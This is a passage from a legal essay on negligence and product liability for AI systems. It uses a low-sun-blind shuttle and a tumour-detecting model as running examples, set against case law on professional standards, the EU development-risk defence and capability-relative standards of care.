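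*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this rule. A doctor had failed to come when a nurse called her to a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and he suffered brain damage and later died. The House of Lords had to consider whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. Experts disagreed, and the health authority won because the opinion against the tube had a logical basis. But the judges held that a court may reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, and that experts must weigh the risks against the benefits in forming their opinion.

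Courts seldom reject medical opinion on this ground, but they have done so over a failure to use available technology. The nearest English equivalent to *Helling* is *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999). A family doctor visited a man who was still unwell after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital, where staff could have scanned his brain. An expert supported the doctor, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because the risk of a bleed, though small, was so serious that leaving the man at home made no sense.

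Deference to the profession spares judges from settling medical disputes and makes their decisions easier to predict, but it also favours old methods. Berz points out that if custom alone set the standard, a doctor who tried a better treatment would risk liability when it went wrong, while one who used the customary treatment would always have a defence.

Courts also use professional standards to decide what a competent reading of an image includes. In *KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, two radiologists had failed to report an abnormality of a child's hips. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* quotes the court's view that a competent radiologist begins with the clinical question but "cannot stop there", and should report an incidental finding if it is clear enough. A hospital that replaced a full reading with a report from a narrowly instructed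 model, like those in Shin's experiments, would probably fall short of this standard.

### Whether AI developers count as professionals

If courts applied to AI developers the professional standard they apply to doctors, developers' own customs would largely decide how much testing for blind spots is enough. Choi considers this possibility in *AI Malpractice*, according to Crootof's review for Jotwell. He thinks judges use the professional standard when competent work can still go badly wrong and they do not trust a jury to recognise that. He rejects the idea that the standard depends on degrees, licences and codes of ethics, because courts applied it to doctors before doctors had most of these.

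To decide whether an occupation should have the protection of a professional standard, Choi asks whether its work depends on discretionary judgement under uncertainty, whether some serious harm is unavoidable even when the work is competent, and whether the people doing it provide an essential service. He thinks AI development meets the first two conditions, because training a model involves judgement learned by trial and error, and even a well-made model will sometimes cause harm. But he thinks it does not yet meet the third, so developers should not have that protection.

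Crootof uses OpenAI to show why the choice of standard matters. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could decide that the company should have done more to prevent harms it had itself identified, or should not have released its model so widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it does more than most comparable companies. The developer of the shuttle's cameras could make the same reply if other developers also tested mostly at midday.

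That possibility is a strong reason to reject a professional standard for AI developers at present. Deference makes sense when a profession has learned from long experience which precautions work and can discipline members who ignore them. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, note that computer science, unlike many fields of engineering, does not require a licence. Even in those fields deference has limits, because American courts compare architects and engineers with their peers only when no law or contract requires more (Clark Hill, *Navigating the AI Revolution*).

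A court can defer to some of a firm's decisions and not others. Crootof observes that the ordinary standard applies to some medical mistakes, such as a pharmacist accidentally supplying the wrong drug. A developer's choice between two training methods might deserve deference, while its failure to pass on a test result would not. The shuttle company has an even weaker claim to deference, because a jury can judge whether a bus should run at seven or at eight without a computer scientist's help.

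### Whether a human service must adopt AI

*The T.J. Hooper* also applies to organisations that use no AI. If a detection system is cheap and catches things that people miss, a company that relies on people alone may have been too slow to adopt it.

Suppose a company's 50 human-driven buses seriously injure two pedestrians a year. If automatic braking reduced these injuries by 27%, the reduction in pedestrian crashes found in research that Kidd and Spivey cite, it would prevent 0.54 serious injuries a year. At $1 million per injury, the system would be worth up to $540,000 a year, or $10,800 per bus. A company that could fit it for $2,000 a year per bus would have difficulty explaining why it had not, unless it ran buses only at night on unlit roads, where the same research found no benefit.

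The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats AI as a tool like any other, and its final statement accepts that professionals can also be negligent for failing to use it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's examples, which include an auditor who has too many transactions to check by hand and a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce's test is what a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have done, judged using expert evidence and any guidance from professional bodies.

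The radiologist could still rely on *Bolam*. As Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains, the question will be whether a responsible body of opinion supports working without the system, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. As long as most hospitals do without the system, the radiologist can easily find such support. As more hospitals adopt it, fewer experts will defend the old practice, and those who do will need better reasons. A claim is more likely to succeed against the hospital, because its radiologists seldom decide what equipment it buys.

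The taskforce is equally concerned about careless use. It expects professionals to make sure someone has tested a system for the task, and to check its output. According to HSF Kramer's summary of the earlier draft, AI can be so hard to check that a court may conclude the professional should not have used it at all. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's position changed little between the draft and the final version. A hospital could therefore be negligent for not using a good tumour detector, and also for letting a general-purpose model identify the cells on its pathology slides.

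### When a doctor may decline to defer

In 2019 Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some kinds of diagnosis once they were demonstrably better than doctors. Berz disagrees that better average performance is enough. In her view, a duty to use a diagnostic system arises only if three conditions hold:

- Regulators have approved it for the purpose, and its use is otherwise lawful.
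- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, has endorsed it.
- Doctors have enough information about its scope, its data and its limitations to judge when to use it.

Once all three hold, Berz would expect doctors to use the system or explain why they did not. A good explanation might be that the patient refused, or that the patient's condition fell outside what the system was designed for. Evidence that the system performed poorly on similar patients would also be enough, but general unease would not. She would require a doctor to follow a particular result only if the system also showed, in terms a clinician can use, what led to it.

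She argues mainly that an average can hide serious errors. She cites research in which models in hospital settings missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. But she attributes such failures largely to training on health records, so they may have little bearing on models that read images. She also fears that a system could benefit most patients while doing worse for people with rare conditions or for minorities who appear rarely in its training data.

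That fear is well founded, but it doesn't mean the hospital should do without the system. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of tumours, whether or not the patient has had lung surgery. A model misses 30% in patients who have had lung surgery and 5% in other patients. If a tenth of all tumours are in the surgical patients, the model's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. Replacing the radiologists with the model would mean fewer missed tumours overall, but three times as many in surgical patients.

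If the hospital uses both the model and the radiologists and investigates whatever either flags, a tumour goes undetected only when both miss it. The miss rate then cannot exceed 5% for most patients or 10% for surgical patients, as long as the radiologists remain as careful as before. False alarms will increase, and the hospital has to take that into account. But a documented blind spot in the model is a better reason to keep the radiologists than to reject the model.

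Berz also argues that a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one. This matters for causation, because the patient has to show that the model would have corrected this doctor's error. The argument is less convincing on breach because, as Berz herself explains, the English standard is objective. A doctor's confidence in their own ability is therefore not enough to justify leaving a helpful tool unused, and a doctor of below-average skill has more reason to use the model.

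Her demand for explanations is also questionable. A coloured overlay that marks the part of a scan a model relied on may reassure a doctor without revealing that the model often fails in patients with surgical scars. A table of miss rates by patient group would reveal this. Berz acknowledges that explanations and confidence scores sometimes overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. For perceptual blind spots, measured performance on similar patients seems more useful than an explanation of the model's answer.

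Causation may be the biggest obstacle to claims for failing to use AI. One commentator in New England Biz Law Update (2026) cites it as a reason such cases have not appeared against American lawyers. The client would have to prove that a particular tool, with a particular prompt, would have changed the outcome. A missed tumour is easier to investigate, because the hospital usually still has the scan. Experts could run the model version on sale at the time and see whether it flags the tumour. Mandagere reports that the English taskforce expects such experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence. The patient would still have to show that the radiologist would have acted on the result.

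Litigation can create a custom. Hurwitz and Lu describe how doctors at first saw X-rays, demonstrated in 1895, as more a toy than a medical tool. American courts began admitting X-ray pictures as evidence in 1897, despite doctors' objections that juries would give them too much weight. Surgeons were soon advised to obtain X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. Hospitals may adopt AI detection for the same reason, before anyone has shown that it improves their patients' health.

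### Technical standards as evidence

A technical standard, such as the ISO 21448 process for listing hazardous conditions, resembles a written custom. Companies often hope that following one will protect them from liability. Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 reported American cases that discussed industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive in the defendant's favour, and that a breach was rarely enough by itself to establish liability.

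In the maritime case *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an electrical safety code and the company's internal rules as relevant evidence of due care, but not as binding. It gave more weight to the breach of a government permit because the permit was backed by a federal statute. American courts can treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the type of harm that occurred. Compliance with the statute is normally not conclusive proof of due care, because the statute sets a minimum and the circumstances may require more.

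States differ on whether juries in product liability cases may hear evidence that a product met industry standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a manufacturer could not use such evidence to defend against a strict liability design claim. The court thought it would shift attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. Other courts let juries hear the evidence and decide how much weight to give it.

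Hurwitz and Lu's survey is better at identifying recurring arguments than at measuring how often each succeeds. They call their sample "not a comprehensive dataset", and it leaves out unreported decisions. They used ChatGPT to look for patterns in the cases and write a first draft, which Hurwitz then revised. One footnote attributes a quotation to Hand that does not appear in his opinion, so anyone relying on the survey's citations should check them. Its main finding is still consistent with *The T.J. Hooper* and *Trimarco*.

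Standards can carry more weight in English medical cases. Berz writes that doctors who follow NICE guidance will ordinarily have strong evidence of reasonable practice, and that those who depart from an established protocol should be ready to explain why. NICE bases its guidance on clinical evidence, but standards bodies are writing many AI standards before much is known about how the systems cause accidents. Hurwitz and Lu expect American courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence for experts to discuss, rather than as safe harbours.

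Some of these standards also don't address how well a system must perceive. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages AI and does not set a maximum rate at which a camera may miss pedestrians. A certificate would show that the shuttle company had procedures for dealing with risk, but the woman on the crossing would ask what the company learned from them about low sun and how it responded.

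The date of a standard also matters. A standard published a year after the accident might help show that a second sensor was practical, but it would be poor evidence of what a careful operator should have known at the time of the accident.

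## The state-of-the-art defence

A supplier may also defend itself by arguing that its shuttle was "state of the art" when it sold it. Lawyers use that phrase in three ways, and each answers a different complaint:

- **Custom:** the product was as safe as others in the industry. This answers a complaint that the defendant was less careful than its competitors, though courts usually treat it only as evidence.
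- **Feasibility:** nobody could have built a safer product at the time for a reasonable cost. This answers a complaint that the design was defective because a better one was possible.
- **Discoverability:** nobody could have found the danger with the science of the time. This answers a complaint that the defendant should have removed the danger or warned about it. In the EU, it can also defeat a claim that does not depend on carelessness.

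The supplier cannot argue that nobody could have discovered that its camera misses people in low sun, because its own manual describes this weakness. That remains true even if competing cameras have the same weakness and no affordable sensor would solve the problem.

### The EU's development-risk defence

Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every possible care. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

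Under the development-risk defence in Article 7(e), the producer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it first supplied the product.

The United Kingdom's version, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, asks whether "a producer of products of the same description" might have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission lost, because it could not show that British courts would read the Act in a way that conflicted with the directive. But the court also explained how narrow the defence is:

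1. The industry's usual practices and safety standards do not matter. The test is the state of knowledge, including the most advanced knowledge in any field.
2. What the producer itself knew does not matter either, because the law presumes that it was informed.
3. The knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

To illustrate when knowledge is accessible, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese journal. A European manufacturer could not realistically know about that work, but it should know about an American study in an international journal. A single scientist's warning can be enough to defeat the defence, even if every other scientist disagrees. So a paper on camera glare, published online a month before the supplier sold the shuttle, could defeat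 it even if no shuttle engineer had read the paper.

### Infected blood and missed tumours

The leading English case on the defence is *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of that time no test could identify the infected bags. The claimants sued under the 1987 Act rather than in negligence.

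The two sides disagreed about what had to be discoverable. The blood authorities said it was the infection in the particular bag, which no test could have found. The claimants said it was the existence of infected bags in the blood supply, which doctors already knew about.

Mr Justice Burton agreed with the claimants. He reasoned that the defence protects producers only from unknown risks. Once a risk is known, the defence no longer covers a producer that continues to supply the product, even if it cannot identify the dangerous items. The authorities' duty to supply blood to hospitals made no difference.

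Courts elsewhere had disagreed about this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused the defence to the producer of a mineral water bottle that exploded because of an undetectable crack, since the danger of such bottles was well known. A court in Amsterdam had accepted it for blood from a donor whose HIV infection was too recent for existing tests to detect. An Australian court had accepted a similar defence for contaminated oysters, but under a statute that referred more clearly to the particular goods sold. Burton's reading fits the purpose of the directive better, because the alternative would protect producers from liability for known risks whenever they could not inspect each item.

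Suppose an AI model misses 3% of tumours on chest scans, and nobody can predict which ones. The developer could truthfully say that it could not have known that the model would miss a particular patient's tumour. Under Burton's ruling, this would not establish the state-of-the-art defence, because the developer knew that the model missed some tumours.

The patient must still prove that the model was defective, which is harder than it was for the blood claimants. An infected bag differed from the product the authorities meant to supply, so Burton called it "non-standard" and readily found it defective. Every copy of the tumour model is the same, and the misses come from its ordinary design. For a standard product, the court would compare the model with others on the market and ask what risks the public knew about and accepted. If rival models missed 10% of tumours, the patient might well fail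 to prove a defect, in which case the developer would not need the defence.

The developer's documentation may do little to lower the public's expectations. In the infected-blood case, doctors had known about the infection but rarely told patients, and Burton held that the doctors' knowledge was irrelevant to what the public could expect. If only the hospital sees the model's miss rate, the developer loses the development-risk defence and gains little help in arguing that the model isn't defective.

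Burton also held that a court deciding whether a product is defective must ignore whether the producer could have avoided the danger. Later English judges disagreed, holding in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, that avoidability can be relevant. An English court might therefore consider the lack of any fix when it decides what safety people were entitled to expect, which is a separate question from whether the risk was known.

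The legal scholar Jane Stapleton had predicted that the directive would rarely demand more of manufacturers than negligence law does. Burton wrote that he had "confounded her pessimism", but the hip cases make her prediction look more accurate.

How far Burton's ruling extends depends on how a court describes the defect. Everyone knows that tumour detectors sometimes miss tumours, and if that general knowledge ruled out the defence, their developers could never use it for a missed tumour. But the blood authorities knew about a specific infection, and Burton left the defence open for problems that nobody had identified. A developer that had published its 3% miss rate might therefore still have a defence if the model unexpectedly failed on scans showing a new type of implant. It would have to prove that nobody could have discovered this failure, which would be difficult if an ordinary test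 on patients with the implant would have revealed it.

A method need not be perfect to make a defect discoverable. The first hepatitis C test detected about 90% of infected donations of one genetic type but only about 30% of the others. Burton also considered the authorities' narrower version of the defence, in case his main ruling was wrong, and found that the infections had been discoverable from March 1990, though routine screening in the UK began only in September 1991.

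### Software and updates under the 2024 directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Great Britain has left the EU and keeps the 1987 Act.

The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly covers software, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Its recitals, which explain the law's purposes, state that AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive exempts open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity.

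The new directive also extends a manufacturer's responsibility beyond the date of sale. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a supplier sells a shuttle in January 2027 and issues an update in June that makes its cameras worse at detecting people, and the shuttle hits someone in July. Under the old directive, the supplier could argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the shuttle. The new directive removes that argument when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from a lack of updates needed to maintain safety.

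A manufacturer is not liable merely because a better version exists, so it can release an improvement without conceding that the previous version was defective. It is also not liable when an owner fails to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied. If the shuttle company ignored an update that fixed the low-sun failure, the woman on the crossing would have a strong negligence claim against the company.

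The development-risk defence survives, but the date at which knowledge is assessed is less clear. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control. If researchers first discovered a blind spot in March, while the supplier was still updating the shuttle, and an accident followed in April, the supplier would argue that the date of sale counts. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the supplier would lose. That reading also fits better with the rule on missing updates, since the supplier could have acted on the discovery.

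The new rules on evidence make it risky to hide test results. If the woman presents enough evidence to make her claim against the supplier plausible, the court must order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the supplier does not comply, the court must presume that the shuttle was defective, although the supplier can rebut this. The court must also presume a defect if the shuttle lacked a logging system that safety law required. In a technically complex case where proof is excessively difficult, the woman need only show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

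Under the directive, courts should also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm does not sound. A claimant could apply this to a pedestrian detector, and perhaps to a tumour detector. The supplier cannot reduce what it owes the woman by blaming the shuttle company's timetable, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the company under national law.

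### Germany and Austria

EU directives need national legislation to take effect between private parties. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 and passed the law that week, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the German rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. heise's *Update for liability law*, which discusses the earlier draft, gives the example of faulty software causing an accident in an autonomous vehicle.

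Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on a draft law closed on 12 November, but the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Until Austria acts, someone injured there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private supplier. They must instead rely on existing Austrian law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive where its wording allows, or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Existing law covers physical goods, so it applies to a shuttle with faulty software but may not apply to a tumour detector that a hospital uses through the cloud.

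Member states can also exclude the development-risk defence, as Luxembourg and Finland did under the 1985 directive. To keep an existing exclusion, a state must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve the public interest and apply only to specific kinds of product. A state could try to justify one for medical AI, for example.

### Alternative designs in the United States

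American courts developed strict products liability in the mid-20th century. By then, according to Lawfare, mass production had put manufacturing beyond the public's view and understanding. For design defects, however, American law now often resembles negligence. Section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, applies the risk-utility test, which requires the claimant to show that omitting "a reasonable alternative design" made the product not reasonably safe. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this as a move towards negligence. Not every state follows the Restatement. California, for instance, allows some claims based on what ordinary consumers expect.

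In a state that follows section 2(b), the woman on the crossing would need to show how the supplier could have made a safer shuttle. An expert's evidence could be enough, and she would not have to build one. The supplier could answer that the technology did not exist, cost too much or would have created new dangers.

*Boatland of Houston v. Bailey*, a 1980 Texas Supreme Court decision, shows how easily feasibility gets confused with custom. Samuel Bailey died in 1973 after his boat hit a tree stump, threw him into the water, then circled back with its motor running and struck him with the propeller. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. The seller introduced evidence that such switches were not available for this kind of boat when it sold Bailey's. The jury did not find the boat defective, and the court held that the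 evidence was admissible. It distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which covered scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of using a device at the time.

A dissenting judge thought the majority had confused custom with feasibility. He considered the switch a cheap, simple idea that had existed for decades, so its absence showed only what the industry had chosen to do. The same dispute could arise over shuttle sensors that fail in low sun. The fact that no shuttle on sale had a sensor that worked in glare would be evidence of custom. It would establish that such a sensor was not feasible only if the supplier also showed why nobody could reasonably have fitted one.

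American courts have also disagreed about liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. The companies said the danger had been unknowable at the time, but New Jersey's highest court refused to allow that defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what science could have discovered decades earlier.

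The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth. It held that a manufacturer's duty to warn depends on the knowledge reasonably available at the time, and limited *Beshada* to its own facts. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available. This is close to the EU's defence, though the EU test is stricter because it includes the most advanced accessible knowledge anywhere. A documented blind spot would defeat either defence, provided the knowledge existed early enough.

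### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

In July 2026, Geistfeld argued that the *Restatement (Third)* could make AI developers strictly liable for every accident their safety systems fail to prevent. The restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and Geistfeld's argument concerns how it extends this idea to malfunctions.

Manufacturers intend an airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it works as specified and a passenger still gets hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers often give a system a goal instead, such as "do not crash". Any crash then departs from what the developer intended and so counts as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because it penalises developers for adding safety measures that reduce harm without eliminating it.

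He proposes returning to an older idea behind strict liability, which he finds in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*. On this view, a product malfunctions when it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned about a system's inherent dangers do not expect perfection, so an accident alone does not prove a malfunction.

The problem depends on how a court identifies the developer's intention. "Detect every pedestrian" is a goal, but a developer might also have a written specification, such as "detect at least 99.9% of pedestrians in daylight". A single miss would not depart from that specification, but a daylight miss rate above 0.1% would. Courts could therefore avoid some of the tax by looking at what the developer promised and tested.

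Geistfeld's solution is easier to apply to a buyer than to a bystander. The supplier warned the shuttle company in the manual to expect failures in low sun, so the company could hardly claim that such a failure surprised it. The woman on the crossing has never seen the manual. If her claim depended on the buyer's expectations, the supplier could weaken it by warning someone else. The warning would help the supplier much less if her claim depended on the public's expectations, as with the blood, where doctors knew of the risk and patients did not.

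### When nobody can fix the blind spot

Documenting a blind spot therefore rules out the argument that nobody could have discovered it, at least from the date of the document. The supplier can still argue that nobody could have fixed it, but showing that the cameras could not have been better is not enough.

The woman could propose changes to parts of the shuttle other than its cameras. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place, and the shuttle already tracks its heading. The supplier could have programmed the shuttle to limit its speed whenever it faced a low sun. Suppose the cameras still reliably detect people within 10 metres in glare, and the shuttle brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It needs about 24 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but only about 4 metres from 15 km/h. An American court could treat the speed limit as a reasonable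 alternative design even though the cameras would be no better.

If no such change would work, an American design claim under section 2(b) will usually fail. The Restatement's commentary allows an exception for a few products so dangerous and of so little use that a court may find them defective even without an alternative design. In the EU, the development-risk defence does not cover a known risk, even one that cannot be fixed. But if courts follow the English hip cases, the lack of a fix may still affect whether the product was defective.

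The shuttle company may have been careless even if no manufacturer could have improved the cameras, because it could have cancelled the early departures. In a negligence claim, the lack of a fix helps the company only if running the service was still better than the available alternatives.

Supplying a product with a known risk is sometimes reasonable. A patient who is bleeding to death needs a transfusion even if it carries a small risk of infection. A hospital with no radiologist on duty overnight might use a tumour detector that also flags urgent findings. If it finds 80 of 100 urgent cases that would otherwise wait until morning, using it is reasonable, provided the other 20 wait no longer than they would have without it. Its use is harder to justify if staff treat a clear result as a reason to postpone the radiologist's review. Even where supplying a product is reasonable, its producer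 may have to compensate the people it injures, as the blood authorities did.

### When a deployer becomes a producer

A deployer that uses a product as supplied can normally be liable only under negligence law and other national rules on fault. But the European Union's 2024 directive defines "manufacturer" broadly enough to include some deployers, who then face strict liability.

| What the deployer does | Is it a manufacturer? |
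|---|---|
| Runs the shuttles as supplied and installs the supplier's updates | No |
| Paints its name on the shuttles | Only if this presents it as their maker |
| Develops driving software for its own fleet | Yes |
| Builds its own pathology tool around a general-purpose model | Probably |
| Retrains a tumour detector without the developer's consent | If the change is substantial |
| Disables the software that slows the shuttle in low sun | Probably |
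| Replaces a broken camera with an identical one | No |

The directive covers a robotaxi firm that develops its own software, even if the firm never sells it, because someone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer. The directive applies when the firm first uses the software commercially. The recitals include products made for publicly funded services, so a public hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool could also be liable.

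A deployer that retrains or disables a feature becomes a manufacturer only if the modification is substantial. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Disabling the low-sun speed limit would probably meet both conditions, unless the supplier had planned for operators to switch it off. The company could avoid strict liability for an accident by proving that the defect was in a part of the shuttle it had not changed.

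Writing instructions for a general-purpose model is harder to classify. A hospital that tells a radiology model to report only lung nodules may cause a dangerous omission, but the developer probably expected customers to write instructions, so this alone may not be a substantial modification. If the hospital combines the model with its own software and image processing to make a new diagnostic tool, a court is more likely to find that the hospital has developed a product. The hospital would then have to answer for the model's documented blind spots as a manufacturer, and could not defend itself by showing that it chose and monitored the model carefully.

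## Standards that vary with capability

As long as the shuttle company runs its vehicles as supplied, a court will judge it mainly by the standard of care in negligence. The lowered and compensating standards are both capability-relative, meaning that what the law requires depends on what the defendant can do. The lowered standard would excuse the company for its weak cameras, while the compensating standard would require extra precautions because of them. A lawyer who asks a court to "take account of" a limitation could therefore mean either standard.

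Courts start from a standard that ignores personal limitations, and any allowance for one is an exception that needs a reason. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and left it there for weeks despite warnings that it might catch fire. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement, which was poor. The court replied, in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

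### Blind pedestrians

On a bright afternoon in July 1940, a nearly blind door-to-door salesman in Philadelphia fell into a trench that workmen had dug across the pavement. He carried no cane and found his way by the dim shapes of poles, trees and hedges. He didn't notice the two-foot bank of earth beside the trench until it gave way under his feet.

In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused the blind salesman compensation. Justice Drew accepted that a blind person may walk alone in a city, but concluded that the salesman should have used a cane, a guide dog or a companion. The salesman had no reason to expect that particular trench, but the court treated him as knowing, like everybody else, that city pavements have holes and obstructions.

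Drew also adopted a lower court's explanation that a blind person does not owe a higher duty than anyone else, but has to be more careful to reach the ordinary standard, using other senses and means to make up for the missing one. Under this compensating standard, the shuttle company would owe pedestrians no more safety than other operators do, but may need a driver or a lower speed to provide it.

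The compensation need not be perfect. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Davis v. Feinstein*, a blind man using a cane fell into an open cellarway. The defence argued that he would have found the hole if the cane had been adequate and he had used it properly. The court rejected this argument, holding that due care requires a blind person to make a reasonable effort to compensate with artificial aids, but not to discover everything a sighted person would see. Similarly, a company that takes every reasonable precaution against glare and still hits someone has met a compensating standard, though it may have failed a fixed one.

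Under the general rule in section 11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person with a physical disability is negligent only if they take less care than a reasonably careful person with the same disability would. This lowers the standard for a blind man by excusing him for not seeing a trench, but also raises it by expecting him to take the precautions a careful blind man would, such as carrying a cane. A defendant who cites only the allowance for not seeing is describing a much more lenient rule than the one courts apply.

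Critics think the Pennsylvania court asked too much of the salesman. In *A Disability-Inclusive Theory of “Ordinary” Care*, Caldwell (2024) objects that current law leaves disabled claimants to accommodate themselves, when defendants should owe accessible care as part of ordinary care. The trench is an example, because the workmen had put a barricade on one side and only loose earth on the side from which the salesman came. Pennsylvania has since passed a statute, *Blind pedestrians*, under which blind people without a cane or dog keep the ordinary rights of pedestrians crossing the road. *Smith v. Sneller* is therefore a doubtful guide to how a Pennsylvania court would treat such a person today.

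Caldwell's objection also applies to machines. If the shuttles fail to detect people in certain clothing, the company should have to compensate for that, and telling pedestrians to dress differently would be a poor answer.

The salesman had endangered only himself, which matters a great deal according to *Negligence and Accommodation* (Dorfman, 2017). Dorfman argues that courts hold defendants to a fixed standard of care but usually judge claimants by their own abilities, although the restatements recommend the same standard for both. In a Jotwell reviewer's summary, courts consider victims' traits when they have failed to protect themselves, but apply an objective standard to people who endanger others. If that is right, the disability cases barely help the shuttle company, because it endangers others.

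The pattern has exceptions. In *Roberts v. State of Louisiana* (1981), the blind operator of a concession stand walked to the toilet without his cane and knocked over an elderly man, who injured his hip. The court found that the operator had not been negligent, after hearing evidence that blind people often manage without a cane in a building they know well. But the court still asked what careful blind people do, and a walking man is far less dangerous than a shuttle.

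### Children and learner drivers

Children are held to a lower standard. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old English schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of the girls in one eye. Her claim against her friend failed because an ordinary fifteen-year-old would not have foreseen the injury. The court did not require the friend to take extra precautions to make up for her age.

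American courts do not apply this lower standard when a child does something dangerous that normally only adults do. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), a thirteen-year-old boy was driving a snowmobile when a younger girl injured her thumb. The Washington State Supreme Court held him to the adult standard, partly because children should not be operating powerful machines.

English law does not lower the standard of care for adult beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston was learning to drive with a friend, Mr Nettleship, beside her. According to e-lawresources' summary, she panicked after a bend, failed to straighten the wheel and hit a lamp post, fracturing his knee. She argued that the standard should be lower for learners, but the Court of Appeal rejected this. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)* reports that Lord Denning relied on the principle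 that an objective standard "eliminates the personal equation". The same commentary applies this reasoning to junior and student health workers, who must reach the minimum level of competence that a patient's safety requires.

Under *Cook v Cook* (1986), a learner driver in Australia owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned this lower standard in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). In that case, a sixteen-year-old boy had overturned a car in the outback, and his supervisor's damages came to more than 9.5 million Australian dollars. Chief Justice Gleeson noted that four judges had tried to apply the lower standard to the accident, separating the effects of inexperience from those of other failings, and had reached four different results.

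A lowered standard for machine perception would cause the same problem. A court would have to decide what it could reasonably expect of a shuttle with these cameras and this software version, and the answer could change with the next update.

Gleeson also observed that the boy "chose to drive", and took on legal responsibility along with the power to kill or injure. In some respects, Gleeson thought, an inexperienced driver might have to be more cautious than an experienced one. Where an activity needs skill to be safe, starting it without that skill can itself be negligent. That is the obvious accusation to make against a company that relies on cameras in low sun, though nobody made it against the boy, who had driven safely for a long distance.

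Mental illness seldom lowers the standard for adults either. In *Carol Creasy v. Lloyd Rusk*, the Indiana Supreme Court explains that many, if not most, American states hold adults with mental disabilities to the same general standard of care as everyone else. English law is similar. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with schizophrenia set fire to himself with petrol and badly burned his nephew. Clyde & Co's *Duty of Care* (2015) reports that the Court of Appeal would make allowance for a medical problem only if it entirely eliminated the man's responsibility, as sleepwalking might.

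### Sudden illness and known conditions

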